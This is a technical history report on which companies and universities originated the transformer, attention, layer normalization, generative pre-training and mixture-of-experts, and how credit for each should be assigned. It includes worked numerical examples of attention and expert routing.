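# Which organizations originated the key innovations behind frontier language models

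## What does it mean to say that an organization originated an innovation?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage. To write, it picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are "open-weight", which means anyone can download them.

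Developers build frontier language models by combining methods from many companies and universities. Six of those methods have been particularly important: the transformer, mixture-of-experts, scaling laws, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Saying who originated each one requires knowing where it fits in the making of a model and deciding what "originated" means, because different meanings give different answers.

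### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier language models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the products, and passes a result on. The connection strengths make up most of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training sets their values by adjusting them a little at a time in response to the model's errors. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

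Work begins with the design of the network. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer. Its central part is attention, a mechanism by which a model weighs the other tokens in a text when it processes one of them. Another design innovation, mixture-of-experts, divides parts of the network into many sub-networks and routes each token through only a few, which reduces computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, to process each token.

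Pre-training comes next and usually takes longest. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, and the exercise was in essence the same throughout: predict the next token, then compare the prediction with the actual text. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, works through an example with a line of Virginia Woolf's, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." Given "Intellectual", the model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the right answer is "freedom". The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 1 in 100 costs 4.6; a probability of 1 in 2 costs only 0.7. A procedure called back-propagation then calculates, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves every parameter slightly in that direction.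 The next exercise starts from "Intellectual freedom", and the right answer is "depends". Added up over a text of T words, this amounts to raising the probability of the whole text, which is a product of such predictions:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second word given the first.

Developers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Nobody can afford to find the right size for such a model by trial and error, so developers plan pre-training with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training computation before the run starts.

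A model fresh from pre-training continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is still trained to predict tokens, but on a smaller set of chosen examples. They then use reinforcement learning, which needs no examples to copy. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In RLHF, the score is based on human preferences, usually through a second model trained on people's comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, also part of post-training, the score typically comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a program passes its tests. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist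 models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists did.

The last stage is use. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks for intermediate steps before the answer, or shows an example of them, without changing the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the value of such steps with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line of the riddle and chose a coffee bean. Current models often write out such steps unprompted because reinforcement learning has trained them to, and developers let users choose how much computation to use for them.

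In practice, development does not divide neatly into four stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller model that its developers call fully open, adds a "mid-training" stage on selected scientific and reasoning text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) treats post-training less as a fixed stage than as a continuing process of eliciting, refining and adding abilities. The main focus of development also changes over time. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Sebastian Raschka (2025) names RLHF as the focus of 2022 and reinforcement learning with automatic checks as the focus of 2025, with pre-training still the foundation for everything. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called reinforcement learning with automatic checks the new major stage of training. Karpathy also said that it took up computing power originally meant for pre-training, so that the models of 2025 stayed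 about the same size but went through much longer reinforcement learning. A ranking of innovations by importance would therefore have looked different in 2022.

### Precursor, first statement, demonstration at scale

Most ideas in this field predate the papers that made them famous. A precursor is earlier work that contains part of an idea but not the method in the form now used. The first statement is the earliest public paper that sets out the method in essentially that form. The demonstration at scale is the work that showed the method's benefits in a large model and so persuaded others to adopt it.

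Decades can pass between an idea and the result that convinces researchers of its value. In the 1980s researchers already knew that neural networks generalize because they spread what they learn across many units. In 2003, as Gundersen recounts, Bengio and colleagues first applied this to language, with a network that predicted the next word and learned a list of numbers to represent each word in the vocabulary. Frontier models still train this way at the conceptual level, but their paper took roughly a decade to have its full effect. As late as 2012, specialists wrote that models based on counts of short word sequences remained far more common, because neural ones took weeks to train. A result in another field, image recognition, convinced many researchers. A network called AlexNet won a 2012 competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Networks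 of its type had existed since the 1980s, but nobody had used graphics chips to train a deep one from end to end on so many images.

Which of the three to credit depends on the purpose. Precursors and first statements show where ideas come from, while demonstrations at scale show which organizations can turn an idea into a working frontier model. Crediting demonstrations favours rich organizations, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The search for precursors, meanwhile, has no natural end. Cottier and colleagues dropped weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large parameter values, from their list of innovations because its origin could go back as far as ridge regression, a statistical method for which they cite a 1943 paper.

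### The case of layer normalization

Layer normalization is a small component that keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control during training. Take a layer with H units, and let aᵢ be the sum that reaches unit i. The method computes the mean and the standard deviation of the H sums,

μ = (1/H) Σ aᵢ  and  σ = √[(1/H) Σ (aᵢ − μ)²],

and replaces each aᵢ with gᵢ(aᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ, where gᵢ and bᵢ are parameters that training sets. Suppose four units receive 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.24, and the rescaled values, before g and b, are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the units receive 20, 40, 60 and 80 instead, the rescaled values come out exactly the same. A sudden change of scale in the sums therefore goes no further.

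The precursor to layer normalization was batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015. Both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Batch normalization computes these for each unit across a batch of training examples, so the result depends on the batch size, and the method is awkward for networks that read sentences of varying length. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) was the first paper to describe the "transposed" calculation, which computes them across all the units of a layer for a single example. It lists Ba and Kiros at the University of Toronto, and Hinton at both the University of Toronto and Google.

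Layer normalization at first looked like a minor variation, and a February 2017 survey, *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, judged it less influential than batch normalization. Later that year, a Google Brain paper introduced the transformer, which included layer normalization. According to Raschka's *Understanding Large Language Models*, the best place for it inside the transformer remained in dispute for years. Still, it or a close variant became standard. *DeepSeek-V4* uses one such variant, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

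Who originated layer normalization depends on which contribution is being credited. Ioffe and Szegedy get credit for the precursor. Toronto and Google share credit for the first statement, although dividing it by author, with Hinton split evenly between his two employers, would give Toronto five-sixths. The transformer is the best candidate for the demonstration at scale, and credit for that goes to Google alone. Cottier and colleagues also credit Google, but they were comparing companies, so they left out of their results any innovation whose authors had only academic affiliations. If Hinton had listed only his university, layer normalization would have been left out too, as was Adam, a training algorithm that Ba co-authored.

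### Why the rule matters, and which one to use

Disagreements about who originated an innovation matter for more than prestige because some people propose to put a country's or an alliance's frontier AI development under a single program, and the record of who originated what is part of the evidence on what would be lost. If the important methods came from many organizations that chose their own lines of research, merging those organizations might prevent similar ideas later. A merger would put less at risk if most of the methods came from one organization, or if rivals were close behind each time. A careless rule for assigning credit can bias this evidence. Counting only companies makes universities look dispensable, and counting only demonstrations at scale tends to favour whoever owned the most computers.

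This report credits the first statement of an innovation to the organizations listed as affiliations on the paper when it first appeared, and counts precursors and demonstrations at scale separately. Organizations share credit for joint papers, so both the University of Toronto and Google get credit for layer normalization. The original affiliations matter because researchers change employers. Cottier and colleagues found that a large publication database had assigned a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper to OpenAI, where one of the authors then worked, although the original listed no company affiliation. Anthropic started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, but OpenAI keeps the credit for what they published while at OpenAI.

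Printed affiliations are imprecise evidence of where an innovation originated. They do not show which author had the idea or whose computers ran the experiments. They also miss work that a company never published, and the public knows little about how developers make the most advanced models. A laboratory may have used a method privately before another published it, in which case the credit goes to the one that published.

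DeepMind counts as one organization and Google's other laboratories, such as Google Brain, together count as another until 2023, when Google Brain and DeepMind merged to form Google DeepMind. Cottier and colleagues make the same distinction because DeepMind historically had significant operational independence from its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet also owned Google, so the relationship between the two organizations was somewhere between open competition and a single program.

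## Who invented the transformer and turned it into a general language model?

Eight Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translating text. Its central mechanism, attention, had come from a university laboratory in Montreal almost three years earlier. Today's language models also depend on pre-training with large amounts of ordinary text. Google researchers tried that in 2015 with an older kind of network, but OpenAI developed the method furthest when few people expected it to produce a general system.

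### Attention before the transformer

In 2014 the newest approach to machine translation used a pair of recurrent neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. The encoder compressed the source sentence into a summary, and the decoder wrote the translation from that summary. The summary was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations got much worse as sentences got longer.

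Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for every source word j. Before the decoder wrote its i-th word, a small additional network gave each source word a relevance score eᵢⱼ. A function called softmax turned the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the decoder received the weighted average cᵢ:

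αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)  and  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Because the weights change smoothly, back-propagation could train the scoring network together with the rest of the model. Spreading the weights over several words also suits translation. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", for example, the model needed both English words to choose "l'", because the French article depends on the noun.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" measured the benefit of attention in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. On English-to-French, a model with attention scored 26.75 and a comparable one without it scored 17.82. Longer training raised the first score to 28.45. Moses, a conventional system built from phrase tables, scored 33.30, but the longer-trained attention model scored slightly higher than Moses on sentences with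 no words outside its vocabulary. The only affiliations listed on the paper are two universities, Jacobs University Bremen and the Université de Montréal.

Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory when he began the project. In an account that Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* reproduces, he traces the idea to translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. He named the system RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last revisions. Bahdanau also says he did not foresee that attention could become a network's core operation. His design added it to recurrent networks, which still did most of the processing.

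By 2016 several groups were using self-attention, in which each word in a text draws information from the other words around it. Cheng, Dong and Lapata at the University of Edinburgh added it to a recurrent network in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016). At Google, Parikh, Täckström, Das and Uszkoreit built a small network without recurrence in *A Decomposable Attention Model* (2016). It judged whether one sentence follows from another, a much easier task than translation, and its basic version ignored word order.

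Facebook was also trying to get rid of recurrence. In May 2017 Gehring and four colleagues there published *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, which described a translation model whose layers each combine a word with its near neighbours, at all positions at once. The model kept attention between decoder and encoder. Its weakness was that it needed several layers to combine information from distant words, and more layers the farther apart they were. Google's paper appeared a month later.

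### How the transformer computes attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence and convolution and relied on attention to move information between words. Uszkoreit (2017), a co-author, gives an example in the blog post *Transformer* with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." A recurrent network has to carry "bank" through every intervening word before it reaches "river", which settles the meaning, while a transformer can connect the two words directly.

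Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers. The layer multiplies that list by three matrices, whose entries are parameters set in training, and so produces three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model compares its query with the keys of all the tokens, which determines how much weight each one gets. It then takes the weighted average of their values. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

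Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each query and key.

Take the three tokens "the river bank" and suppose that the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. Suppose also that the first number in each value has to do with water and the second with money. (The numbers in a real model rarely have such neat meanings.) The invented keys and values below then give these weights:

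| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |

The third column is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For "river" that is 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 = 4. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each scaled score, giving 1, 7.39 and 2.72, then divides each by their total, 11.11. The new list for "bank" is 0.090 × (0, 0) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (4, 4), or about (7.6, 1.0). The value for "bank" was split evenly between water and money, but the output is mostly water.

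The division by √d is the "scaled" part of scaled dot-product attention. Dot products of long lists tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so a typical score for the paper's lists of 64 numbers is around 8 or -8. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Small changes to the parameters would then barely affect the output, so training would get little signal about how to adjust them. Even in the small example, leaving out the division raises the weight on "river" from 0.665 to 0.867.

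A transformer layer runs several attention calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The original model used eight of these "heads". Translation quality was 0.9 BLEU lower with a single head than with the best setting, and also somewhat lower with 32 heads. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each token separately. The model had six of these layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token to mark its position.

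The decoder also has a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that softmax gives it zero weight. With a mask, "river" in the example could draw on "the" and itself but not on "bank". The mask prevents the model from copying the word it is supposed to predict.

### Why it trains faster, and how well it translated

A recurrent network cannot compute its hidden state at word 100 until it has finished word 99, so extra processors do not shorten the wait. A transformer is better suited to graphics chips, which are fast because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. It computes the scores for every pair of tokens in a text through the matrix product QKᵀ. During training, the correct next word is already known at every position, so the model can make and check all its predictions for a text in parallel. When it generates text, it still has to finish one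 token before it can start the next.

Attention also needs less arithmetic than recurrence when texts are short. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that the work in a self-attention layer grows with n²d, where n is the number of tokens and d here is the length of the list of numbers for each token. In a recurrent layer, it grows with nd². For a 50-token sentence and lists of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. Once n exceeds d, self-attention needs more arithmetic than recurrence, which is why transformers need so much computation for very long texts.

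The researchers trained two sizes of model on one machine with eight Nvidia graphics chips, the base model for 12 hours and the big model for three and a half days. They compared the results with those of earlier systems, including Google's own recurrent translator and Facebook's convolutional one.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
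|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google recurrent | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook convolutional | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The German result is clearer than the French one. In German, even the base model beat every earlier system, with about a third of the computation of Facebook's single model. In French, the base model fell behind. The paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text, and the lower score would put it just below Facebook's ensemble. The big model used about one-fiftieth of the ensemble's computation. These comparisons rely on estimates of computation, calculated by multiplying training time by the number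 of chips and an assumed speed for each chip.

They also found early evidence that the design could do more than translate. A four-layer transformer with little task-specific adjustment scored 92.7 at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, against 93.3 for the best specialized system.

### How the Google team formed

The paper describes its eight authors as equal contributors in random order, and a footnote lists each person's contributions. *The Fateful Eight* (Levy, 2024), a *Wired* article based on interviews with all of them, describes how they came together. No manager assigned the project. Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on answering questions in Google search, began thinking about self-attention around 2014. After the small 2016 model worked, his co-authors on it turned to applying it in Google products such as search, and none of them wanted to pursue the larger version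 he had in mind. His father, a well-known computational linguist, was doubtful about abandoning recurrent networks.

In 2016 Uszkoreit suggested self-attention to Illia Polosukhin, whose team needed to answer search questions within milliseconds. Polosukhin brought in Ashish Vaswani from Google Brain, and the three wrote a design document. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones joined from elsewhere in Google. Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto undergraduate, were working on a related project at Google Brain and merged it with this one.

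By early 2017 the model was only about as good as the best alternatives. Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, then overheard the group talking as he walked down a corridor. He joined, rewrote the code his own way and got much better results. The paper's footnote supports this division of labour, crediting Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and Shazeer with scaled dot-product attention and multi-head attention. The team then removed and replaced components one after another to see which mattered, and finished in time for a conference deadline in May. According to Levy, the last French scores came in about five minutes before they submitted the paper, which may help explain the two different numbers.

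Credit for first describing the transformer goes almost entirely to Google. The paper lists Gomez under the University of Toronto, but according to a footnote, he did the work at Google Brain. Google did not act as a single decision-maker, however. Colleagues turned the idea down, and it survived because Uszkoreit could take it to other teams.

### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked at the Technical University of Munich in the early 1990s, dates the transformer's origin to 1991. He gave his account of the field's origins in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) and again in *Munich 1991* (June 2026), where he calls a technical report of 26 March 1991 "the first kind of Transformer". David Ha of the Japanese company Sakana AI wrote the preface to *Munich 1991* and supports its broader argument that the main components of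 modern AI date from 1991.

The 1991 method is a "fast weight programmer". One network, which learns slowly through training, rewrites the connection strengths of a second network as each new input arrives. In modern terms, it produces a key k and a value v for each input and adds their product to a table of connection strengths W, which serves as a memory. A later query q then reads from the table:

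Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  output = Wₜqₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · qₜ)

The sum on the right is attention without the softmax. It weights each value in proportion to the match between its key and the query. In the "river bank" example, it gives 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (4, 4) = (48, 8). Dividing by the total score of 6 gives (8, 1.3), close to the transformer's (7.6, 1.0). *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed this equivalence formally. Schmidhuber had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can check the algebra.

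The equivalence holds for "linear" transformers, a later variant that drops the softmax so that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's wording, since he calls the 1991 design the predecessor of the "normalized quadratic" transformer, meaning the 2017 one. A fast weight programmer must compress the whole text into a table of fixed size, and Schlag and colleagues derive a limit on how much such a memory can hold. The 2017 transformer keeps every key and value and can use any of them later, but this takes more computation. Interest in the older approach has revived, and *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* surveys a family of recent networks built on it.

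Critics reply that the 1991 work neither influenced the later researchers nor produced a working language system. Turing Post found no evidence of influence, and Bahdanau says that attention arose independently in Bengio's laboratory. Turing Post also points out that Schmidhuber's 1992 paper on the method does not use the word "attention". This objection is weak because the same mechanism can have different names, and his 1993 follow-up did refer to internal "spotlights of attention". A lack of influence does not settle priority either, since someone can invent a method first without influencing later work.

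The newsletter author akmaier makes the stronger objection in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), accepting the mathematical equivalence but crediting the Google team's 2017 paper with combining scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads, position information, normalization, a training recipe and calculations that suit modern chips. Other developers copied that combination. The 1991 work is best treated as a precursor, though a closer one than most histories acknowledge, since very few precursors contain so much of the later mathematics.

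### Pre-training before GPT

The 2017 transformer learned from sentences paired with their translations. Most language tasks at the time similarly required examples that people had labelled by hand, and collections of these were small. Ordinary text was plentiful, so several groups looked for a way to train models on it before using labelled examples.

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le at Google trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in unlabelled text, then used its parameters as the starting point for a labelled task. On one task, classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, this pre-training cut the error rate from 13.5 percent to about 7.6 percent. A variant that learned to reproduce its input did slightly better, at 7.2 percent. Developers now follow the same sequence of pre-training and fine-tuning on a much larger scale.

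Two papers in early 2018 made the approach popular. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder pre-trained a network on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and adapted it to six classification tasks. On one task, their method, ULMFiT, needed 100 labelled examples to match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. Howard worked at fast.ai, a small teaching and research group, and Ruder at an Irish university and a start-up. Peters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington introduced ELMo in *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*. ELMo represented each word as a list of numbers that varied with the surrounding sentence. Supplying these lists to other systems improved the best results on six tasks. Both methods still used recurrent networks.

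The step from a translation system to a general text predictor also came from Google. In January 2018, Liu and colleagues, including Kaiser and Shazeer from the transformer team, published *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, on writing encyclopedia articles from long source documents. They removed the encoder, which would have processed the sources, and joined the sources and the article into a single sequence. They then trained the decoder to predict each next token. The paper applied this design only to writing articles, but nearly all frontier language models today share its basic form.

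### GPT-1 and BERT

OpenAI, then a research laboratory less than three years old, combined the two lines of work. According to Levy, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who knew the transformer team from his time at Google, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the new design. Radford, Narasimhan, Salimans and Sutskever published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* in June 2018. The model, now known as GPT-1, was a 12-layer decoder-only transformer with about 117 million parameters. The paper cites Liu and colleagues for the design and identifies Dai and Le's work and ULMFiT as the closest earlier work.

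The researchers pre-trained GPT-1 on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, changing its structure as little as possible. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they joined the two into one sequence with a separator and added a single output layer. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks they tried, which covered inference, question answering, similarity of meaning and classification. It improved on the previous best by 8.9 percentage points at choosing the right ending for a short story and by 5.7 points on reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

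The team also tested how much pre-training and the transformer each contributed. Without pre-training, the same transformer's average score across tasks fell by 14.8 points. With pre-training but a recurrent network in place of the transformer, the score fell by 5.6 points. Pre-training therefore mattered more than the architecture at this size, although the comparison could not show how either network would perform with a thousand times more computation. In another experiment, which better anticipated OpenAI's later work, the team gave the pre-trained model some tasks without fine-tuning it. To judge a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Performance was modest but rose steadily during pre-training.

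Google responded in October 2018 with BERT, which Devlin, Chang, Lee and Toutanova described in *BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding*. BERT keeps the transformer's encoder and discards the decoder. In its main training task, the training program selects 15 percent of the tokens and hides most of them, and the model has to recover them from the words on both sides. GPT-1 could use only the words to the left, which is a disadvantage in tasks that involve understanding a finished text. One version of BERT, built at roughly the size of GPT-1 for comparison, averaged 79.6 on a group of standard tests against GPT-1's 75.1. A larger version with 340 million parameters reached 82.1.

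BERT is poorly suited to writing because it learns to fill in isolated gaps and has no natural way to continue a passage. Even so, a reader of both papers at the end of 2018 could reasonably have concluded that Google had the better method. In 2019 Google began using BERT in search, where this limitation hardly mattered.

### GPT-3 and the larger bet

OpenAI stayed with next-token prediction and made its models bigger. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. Google's T5, from October 2019, had 11 billion parameters and also produced text as output. But T5 learned mainly by filling in missing passages, and Google then fine-tuned it for particular tasks. OpenAI was testing whether a sufficiently large text predictor would need fine-tuning at all.

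*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 14,000 times the estimate for the big translation model of 2017. The researchers trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and tested them without changing any parameters. A "zero-shot" test gave the model only a description of the task. A "few-shot" test placed worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text before the question.

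On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples and 71.2 percent with several, which matched or exceeded systems fine-tuned for the task. Given several examples, it also predicted the last word of a passage correctly 86.4 percent of the time, up from the previous record of 68 percent. The effect of size was clearest in arithmetic, where the full model, given several examples, added two-digit numbers without error and the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time. People who read short news articles correctly judged whether a human or GPT-3 had written them 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

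GPT-3 did poorly on other tests. It did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a task that requires comparing two passages and so suits a model like BERT. On SuperGLUE, a group of harder language tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. OpenAI also disclosed that a software error had left parts of some test sets in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. Its own checks suggested that the effect on most scores was small.

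OpenAI deserves credit for GPT-3 as a demonstration at scale. Google had published the architecture, the decoder-only version and an early form of pre-training followed by fine-tuning. OpenAI contributed the combination of generative pre-training with a transformer, then spent far more than anyone else on finding out how far that approach could scale. Levy reports that around the time of the 2017 paper, Shazeer proposed to Google executives that the company abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead, an idea that even Kaiser found ridiculous at the time. Uszkoreit told Levy that Google could realistically have had GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. That is a participant's judgment in hindsight, but Google had the researchers and chips to make it plausible. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, defended the company's caution about releasing a chatbot by saying it could do more after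 people had seen how the technology worked.

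## Who developed mixture-of-experts models?

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, whereas GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. In 1991, researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed training networks as competing experts. In 2017, Google published the modern version, in which most experts are inactive for any given token. Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026 build on a redesign that DeepSeek published in 2024.

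### From competing experts to sparse layers

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described a system of separate networks that each learn to handle part of the training data. Two of the researchers were at MIT and two, including Geoffrey Hinton, were at Toronto. In a vowel recognition task, the system divided the problem into parts that very simple networks could solve. In follow-up work by the same researchers, Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, compared the system with a single network on vowel recognition, and Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, extended it to split a problem into regions and then split those regions again.

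These early mixtures did not save computation, because every expert processed every example. A gating network decided how much each expert's answer counted, and the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever placed mixtures inside a deeper network and suggested that skipping some experts could reduce the work. Other researchers, including Bengio, proposed different ways to switch parts of a network on and off for each example, but none showed large gains. Graphics chips handle long runs of arithmetic much better than constant branching, and the experiments used at most 600,000 images, too few to train a very large model.

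*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made mixture-of-experts work on language and was the first paper to describe it in essentially its present form. It appeared in January, five months before the transformer paper, which Noam Shazeer also co-wrote. Six of its seven authors, including Hinton, listed Google Brain as their affiliation, and one listed the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, so the two institutions share the credit.

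### How a router divides the work

For each token, a small gating network, now usually called the router, gives every expert a score. The layer keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights with softmax. Only those k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights:

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)  and  G(x) = softmax(TopK(H(x), k))

Here x is the list of numbers for the token, H(x) holds the router's scores and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. TopK replaces every score outside the top k with minus infinity, so softmax gives it a weight of zero. Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2:

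| Expert | Router's score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.731 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | not computed |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.269 | (0, 10) |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.731 × (10, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 10), or about (7.3, 2.7). Backpropagation trains the router along with the experts, because a small change in either of the two selected scores changes the output.

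If each expert has a million parameters, this layer has 4 million in total, but only 2 million are active for each token. With 400 experts, it would have 400 million in total and still 2 million active. The amount of arithmetic per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. Parts that process every token, such as attention, count toward both figures.

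Shazeer and colleagues tested whether adding parameters that go unused for most words improves a model. They placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two recurrent layers and raised the number of experts from 4 to 4,096, keeping four active for each word so that the computation per word stayed about the same. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. The largest model had 24 percent lower perplexity than ordinary models that used the same computation. With more training text, the gains continued up to 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters, then shrank at 131,072 experts.

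One of their models slightly beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with 6 percent as much arithmetic per word. The saving in chip time was smaller, because the new model still used about 13 percent as many chip-hours, training for 15 hours on 16 chips, compared with 59 hours on 32 chips of the same type for the previous best model. Experts use chips less efficiently because each expert receives only a fraction of the data. If a chip processes 1,024 words at a time and each word goes to 4 of 4,096 experts, an average expert gets one word. The researchers therefore pooled the words from all their chips before sending them to the experts.

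They also added experts to Google's recurrent translation system, which raised its BLEU score from 24.91 to 26.03 on English-to-German and from 39.22 to 40.56 on English-to-French. Within months, the big transformer, which had no experts, passed both scores.

### Why routers overload a few experts

Without a mechanism to balance the load, routers tend to send most tokens to the same few experts. An expert that does slightly better early in training gets more tokens, learns faster, and so gets higher scores from the router. The others get too few tokens to catch up. Experts usually sit on different chips, so chips with rarely used experts also have to wait for the busy ones.

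Shazeer and colleagues balanced the load across experts by adding a penalty to the loss when the experts' total gating weights or expected numbers of tokens were uneven. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load without a penalty. With a small penalty on both, it had 1.14 times the average, and perplexity fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

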